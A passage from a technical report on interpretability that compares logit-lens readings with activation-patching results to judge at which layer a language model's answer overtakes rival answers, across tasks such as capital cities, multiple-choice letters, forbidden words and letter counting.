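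In one example from the same model, the hidden state at "ashamed" lost the token's identity in the last layers. The token's own input vector was the closest to the hidden state through layer 9, second closest at layer 10, and outside the top five at layers 11 and 12, where the neighbours included "later" and "courses". This version of BERT classifies reviews instead of predicting the next token, so its last layers may not resemble those of GPT-2 or Llama. The study did not report whether the replacements changed any classifications. Making the same replacements in a next-token model and recording the logits of rival answers would show how much predictions change when the raw embeddings are close.

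## Where in the network one answer overtakes its rivals

The distances among a model's fixed vectors rarely determine which answer wins, so the outcome must depend mostly on the layers between input and output. Researchers define the layer at which an answer is "resolved" in two ways, and the two definitions can give layers separated by a large part of the network's depth. Logit-lens readings often seem to show that the answer is chosen in the last few layers, just before scoring, but that conclusion may depend on which definition is used.

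### Two meanings of "resolved"

The first is about reading. An answer is resolved at the settling layer, which in symbols is

ℓ* = min { ℓ : top(k) = top(L) for every layer k ≥ ℓ },

where top(k) is the lens's top token after layer k and L is the last layer. Suppose the top tokens in an eight-layer model are "the", "the", "a", "London", "Paris", "London", "Paris", "Paris". The settling layer is 7, although "Paris" first led at layer 5.

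The second is about control, which activation patching tests. Velmurugan patches the state at the last position from one prompt (the donor) into another (the recipient) and fits a regression over many pairs of prompts:

z(patched) = α + β · z(donor) + γ · z(recipient).

The three z values are an answer's logit relative to its rivals in the patched run, the donor's own run and the recipient's own run. The answer follows the copied state if β is near 1 and γ is near 0, and the copy made no difference if β is near 0 and γ is near 1. An answer is resolved in this sense from the layer where β comes close to 1.

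### How late the top token settles

*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* measured settling layers in the same six models whose consecutive tokens were rarely neighbours. In five of the six, more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The share ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, where the median token settled 87% of the way through the layers.

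Llama's figure is only slightly above the roughly 25% of tokens that would settle in the last quarter of the layers if settling were spread evenly. Llama also fell into a loop of 45 different tokens in one run. The next token in a loop may be easy to settle early, in which case part of the contrast with gpt-oss-20B comes from the text rather than the model.

The preprint also measured how spread out the lens's probabilities were, using the Shannon entropy of its 256 most probable tokens. The entropy first rose with depth, then fell around the middle of the network, before the top token settled. Together with earlier work on the order in which tokens settle, this suggests that the model first reduces the number of likely candidates, then settles on the top token, and then on the tokens ranked just below it. If so, the model rules out many candidates well before the last quarter of the network.

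Settling is a strict measure because a single late change of leader resets it. That change could be between two spellings of the same word, or between two tokens that were nearly tied all along, and Brett's margins showed that near-ties are common.

*The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied "early exit", which saves time by stopping the computation at an intermediate layer. It compared each layer's lens logits with the final ones by cosine similarity and found that in gpt-oss-20B the two were already similar in early layers. This need not contradict the figure already given for that model, because the cosine covers the whole vocabulary, while settling depends on the top one or two tokens. For example, the logits (10, 9, 0) and (9, 10, 0) have a cosine of 0.99 but different top tokens.

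Wei and colleagues also estimated how much computation a model could skip if the similarity between each layer's logits and the final ones were known in advance. If accuracy was allowed to fall by up to about 5 points, gpt-oss-20B could skip 7% of its layers on a general-knowledge test and 4% on maths problems. Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B could skip less than 1% on either. These figures are roughly consistent with answers settling late, even in the model whose logits seemed close to final early on.

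### Following named rivals

A settling layer does not show which tokens were competing. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Jennifer Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) chose the rivals in advance. One task asks for the capital of a country or US state. For 42 of the 62 places, the rival was the most populous city, such as Chicago for Illinois, whose capital is Springfield. For the other 20, it was a less tempting city, such as Marseille for France. They used the lens to read the log-odds of the capital's first token against the rival's at every layer of 18 base models, which ranged from 124 million to 405 billion parameters.

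Their "change of mind" score measures how far the rival was ahead at its best. If m is the lowest log-odds at any layer, and m is below zero, the score is

min(0, final log-odds) − m.

Log-odds that fall to −2 and end at 3 give a score of 2. If they end at −0.5 instead, the score is still 1.5, so a model can have a high score without reaching the right answer.

Scores were higher when the rival was the most populous city. OLMo-2 13B ranked that city above the capital in its middle layers and below it in later layers. GPT-2 ranked the most populous city higher throughout, while Llama-3.1 405B ranked the capital higher throughout. Mid-sized models had the highest scores, including on items without a tempting rival. Results were similar with the tuned lens for the models that had one.

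A crossover like OLMo's may not show a wrong answer being overruled. "Chicago" is probably more common in text than "Springfield", and "Paris" more common than "Marseille". If the middle layers simply favour the more common city, the wrong answer would lead early for Illinois and the right one for France, as Hu and colleagues found. They did not copy any hidden states, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

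The rival answers are more alike in multiple-choice questions because they are single capital letters, which Peng and colleagues found in one cluster of output vectors. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave four instruction-trained models 100 questions from each of four datasets and ranked the four option letters by their lens logits at each layer. They then found the layer where the average rank of the model's eventual choice improved most. The table gives that layer and the lens's accuracy on one dataset, CommonsenseQA, where guessing would give 25%.

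| Model | Layer of the largest jump | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 (56%) | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 (63%) | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 (69%) | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 (80%) | 30% | 56% | 72% |

Aravindan and Kejriwal describe this as the layer where the model commits to its answer. That seems fair for Qwen, where the average rank of the eventual choice improved from 2.42 to 1.01. In Llama it improved only from 2.54 to 1.52, so many of Llama's final letters were not yet ranked first. By this definition, every model also has such a layer, since some jump is always the largest.

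The layer where accuracy jumps was fairly stable. Further training on the task didn't change it in seven of eight comparisons, though on the hardest dataset the jump came at layer 23 in Llama and layer 33 in Granite. With Roman numerals as labels, Qwen's jump stayed at layer 25 but raised its accuracy only to 57%. The later layers raised it to 77%, so they matter more when the labels are unusual.

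The last layers seem to matter more in the next two tasks. *Semantic Gravity Wells* tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 questions with one-word answers, with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. When told not to use it, the model still used the forbidden word in 5% of sampled answers if the word's probability without the instruction was below 20%, and in 44% if that probability was at least 80%.

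The model has 28 layers, numbered from 0. In layers 0 to 21, the lens gave the forbidden word almost no probability, whether or not the model went on to output it. Successes and failures diverged in layers 22 to 27. Among the questions with a likely word, that word's final probability in failures was 0.94 without the instruction and 0.86 with it. In successes, it was 0.93 without the instruction and 0.22 with it. The word's probability in successes rose until about layer 25 and then fell. A failure is defined as a case in which the model outputs the word, which partly accounts for the final gap but does not determine the layer at which the groups diverge.

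Character counting provides similar but weaker evidence. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how many times a letter occurs in a word. The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Yet in most layers, linear probes recovered the count from the hidden state at the word's last token more than 80% of the time. Probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B was consistently below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model answers.

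For questions the model got wrong, Datta and colleagues then tracked the lens's probability for the wrong answer minus its probability for the right one. The last layer raised the probability of the model's usual answer by about 30 points in Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answered "1", and by about 7 in Llama-3.2-3B, which answered almost at random. They conclude that late layers suppress a correct answer the model had already computed.

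However, the probability gap can widen even if nothing suppresses the right answer. If the wrong answer goes from 5% to 50% and the right one from 4% to 30%, the gap grows from 1 point to 20 while the right answer gains probability. Since all of these questions ended in a wrong answer, some gap had to open once the lens began to assign probability to the digits. The model may also never have converted the count into a form that could be read out with the output vectors. In the earlier study of models that count items badly, the count lay in directions nearly perpendicular to the output vectors.

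### When a copied state controls the answer

Velmurugan compared reading and control in the same experiment, using 128 pairs of the prompts that tell a model to love a number and then ask for its favourite animal. The prompts in each pair differed only in the three-digit number. He patched each pair in both directions at five depths in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 70B version. The table gives β for the copied state and γ for the prompt that received it.

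| Depth of the copy | 8B: copied state | 8B: receiving prompt | 70B: copied state | 70B: receiving prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.007 | 0.989 |
| 50% | 0.038 | 0.943 | 0.773 | 0.189 |
| 75% | 0.592 | 0.435 | 0.938 | 0.072 |
| about 90% | 0.780 | 0.244 | 0.948 | 0.061 |
| about 97% | 0.974 | 0.031 | 0.984 | 0.020 |

Copying a state at half depth had almost no effect on the answer in the 8B model but largely determined it in the 70B model. Averaged over all depths, the effect was 0.254 in the 8B model and 0.540 in the 70B model, and it was larger in the 70B model for all 18 animals.

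The lens did not show this difference. For each layer, Velmurugan correlated an animal's lens logit with its final score across the numbers. Averaged over depth, the correlation was 0.259 in the 8B model and 0.269 in the 70B model, a difference small enough to be chance. The correlation reached half of its final value at 72% of the depth in one model and 74% in the other. In the 8B model, control therefore developed at about the same depth as the lens's ability to read the result, but in the 70B model it developed well before the lens could read most of the result.

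Relative depth exaggerates the contrast in one respect, because half depth is layer 40 of 80 in the 70B model but layer 16 of 32 in the 8B model. Velmurugan does not claim that control arrives at an earlier layer number in the larger model. With eight layers remaining, β was 0.948 in the 70B model and 0.592 in the 8B model, so the larger model had less left to determine.

The result passed several checks. When Velmurugan matched the patched runs with the wrong donor numbers, β stayed near zero, and copying a state into its own run changed nothing. His first way of computing control failed a shuffling check in an early test, so he replaced it before running the main comparison. However, the experiment covers only one pair of models, and swapping one number for another shows only when the number's influence on which animal the model names becomes fixed, not when it becomes fixed that the model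 will name an animal at all.

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) had already used patching to find a similar order of events in multiple-choice questions, in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, first released in 2024. They used questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" with four options. They ran each question twice, with the right answer under a different letter each time, and copied the model's state at the last position from one run to the other.

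In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying a state from before layer 24 did not change the predicted letter on this simple task. Copying a state from layer 24 did, and no later layer undid the change. The lens showed the largest gains for the chosen letter later, at layers 26 and 29. Layer 24 also had the largest effect on a harder dataset, where layers 22 and 23 had a small effect. Wiegreffe and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly in both versions, so they did not test how it makes mistakes.

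When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and a small Qwen model sometimes gave high scores to A, B, C and D first and switched to the letters in the prompt only in late layers. A plausible explanation is that the models found the right option first and its label later, which would look like a late change of answer on the lens.

### How control can come before readability

The lens measures only the part of a hidden state that lies along the output vectors. Suppose the vectors in the invented model from the start of the report have a third number, which is 0 in every output vector, so that "Paris" is (1, 0.5, 0) and "London" is (1, −0.5, 0). After a middle layer, the hidden state is (2, 0, 3) for the prompt about France and (2, 0, −3) for the prompt about England. The lens gives both cities a logit of 2 for both prompts.

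If a later layer then adds the third number to the second, the states become (2, 3, 3) and (2, −3, −3). The odds are about 20 to 1 for Paris in the first and about 20 to 1 for London in the second. Copying the middle state from the England prompt into the France prompt changes the answer from Paris to London, although the lens gives the same output for both middle states.

Here the lens would place settling at the later layer. But that layer applies the same rule to every prompt, and the information that distinguishes the prompts was already in the state. Late settling can therefore mean that the last layers convert an answer into a form aligned with the output vectors. A tuned lens could learn this rule and place settling at an earlier layer for the same run.

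A copied state can control the answer before the model has computed that answer. If an experimenter copied the states at every position before the first layer, the answer would follow the donor prompt completely, even though no layer had computed anything yet, because this amounts to swapping the prompts. In the 70B model, the state at half depth may likewise hold little more than the number, leaving later layers to work out its effect on the animals. Control at the last position shows that the information distinguishing the two prompts has reached that position.

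A model can also choose its answer at an earlier position in the text. It might work out "Springfield" at the word "Illinois" and move the result to the last position many layers later. Copying states only at the last position would then make the choice appear to happen in a later layer than it did. An experimenter would have to copy states at the earlier positions too to detect this.

### What raises and lowers a candidate

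Researchers have also tried to determine whether attention or the perceptrons (also called feed-forward layers) promote a candidate, and which of them hold it back. The firmest result is for multiple-choice questions. Wiegreffe and colleagues copied attention and perceptron updates separately, and traced the choice of letter to attention in one to three middle layers. In later layers, a few attention heads raised the chosen letter's probability.

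For forbidden words, *Semantic Gravity Wells* used direct logit attribution, which splits a token's final logit into one term per update. Leaving the normalisation's learned gains aside, an update m contributes

(m / r) · u_t,

where r is the root mean square of the final hidden state before normalisation. For words that were likely without the instruction, the last perceptron added 9.7 logits to the forbidden word in successes and 12.4 in failures. The last attention layer subtracted 1.2 and 0.8.

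These figures are contributions to one token's logit, but which token wins depends on the differences between logits. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that layer 31 of Olmo raised the logits of all tokens, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. If Qwen's last perceptron does something similar, much of the 9.7 or 12.4 does not affect which token wins. Subtracting the perceptron's contribution to the leading alternative's logit would settle this.

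It is also hard to tell how attention contributes to obeying the instruction. Averaged over layers, the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. Replacing a single layer's attention update with the one from the run without the instruction changed the word's probability by at most 0.10.

In the counting task, lens readings showed most of the shift against the right answer in the last two layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last attention layer accounted for about 9 points, the last perceptron for 8 and the one before it for 4. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost all of the shift (7.5 points) came from the last perceptron. Patching only partly supported these readings. One attention head in Qwen's last layer lowered the preference for the right answer by 10–15% of the gap between the two prompts, and no head consistently carried the count to the end of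 the prompt.

Neither kind of update has a fixed role across these tasks. Late attention works against the wrong word in one Qwen2.5 model and against the right number in another. The last perceptron may be more consistent, since it favoured the model's default answer in both, the expected word in one and "1" in the other. Two tasks in one model family are weak evidence for a general rule, and both results rest mainly on readings at the output rather than interventions.

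### Whether the last layers must decide

Static geometry does not determine which answer wins, so the hidden state must. The inference at the start of the section goes wrong in its next step, which concludes that the last layers determine the winner because they produce the final hidden state. The logit gap between two rivals depends on the sum of all the layers' updates. An update from layer 10 counts as much as one of the same size and direction from layer 30, so any layer can supply the part that separates them.

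The patching results show that in some tasks the outcome is largely fixed earlier. In the 70B Llama model, the effect of the number was mostly in place at half depth, and Olmo's letter was in place at three-quarters depth. When Scott and colleagues swapped ambiguous words in the middle layers, much of the prediction also carried over.

The forbidden-word study, *Semantic Gravity Wells*, has the best evidence for the opposing view, but its main figures need careful interpretation. For 250 of the questions, the study copied the last position's state from the run without the instruction into the run with it. In successes, this raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38 at the last layer. Copying the state after the last layer always reproduces the answer given without the instruction, so the 0.38 is the full effect of the instruction on these questions. Copies at earlier layers show where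 that effect comes from.

Copies after layer 25 or any earlier layer raised the word's probability by at most 0.07. Each copy in effect erased the instruction at that position, but layers 26 and 27 still removed most of the word's probability, presumably by using information from the instruction earlier in the prompt. A copy after layer 26 raised the probability by 0.24, and layer 27 still removed another 0.14. In these cases, the last two layers do more than convert a choice already made into word probabilities.

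In failures, by contrast, the copied state lowered the word's probability by 0.14 to 0.15 after layers 24 and 25, and by no more than that later. The sample included equal numbers of questions at each level of the word's normal probability. In failures with an unlikely word, naming the word tended to make it more likely, and that boost was already in the state by layer 24. In this one model and task, the instruction's helpful effect appeared in the last two layers and its harmful effect somewhat earlier.

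The scoring rule also gives no reason to expect one answer to overtake another at a later layer when their output vectors are similar. Moving u_b closer to u_a along a straight line shrinks the logit gap at every layer but does not change its sign, so one still overtakes the other at the same layer. Real pairs differ in direction as well as distance, and choosing between similar answers often requires finer distinctions, so one may overtake the other later for those reasons.

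An experimenter could test whether embedding similarity affects where one answer overtakes another by comparing rival pairs with high and low cosine similarity, matched for frequency and for how often the model gets them right. For each pair, the experimenter would record the layer from which the logit lens keeps the two answers in their final order, and the layer from which a hidden state copied into another run controls the difference between their logits. If only the logit-lens layer came later for similar pairs, similarity would be affecting when the answer becomes readable. If both layers came later, the model would need more layers to separate similar answers.
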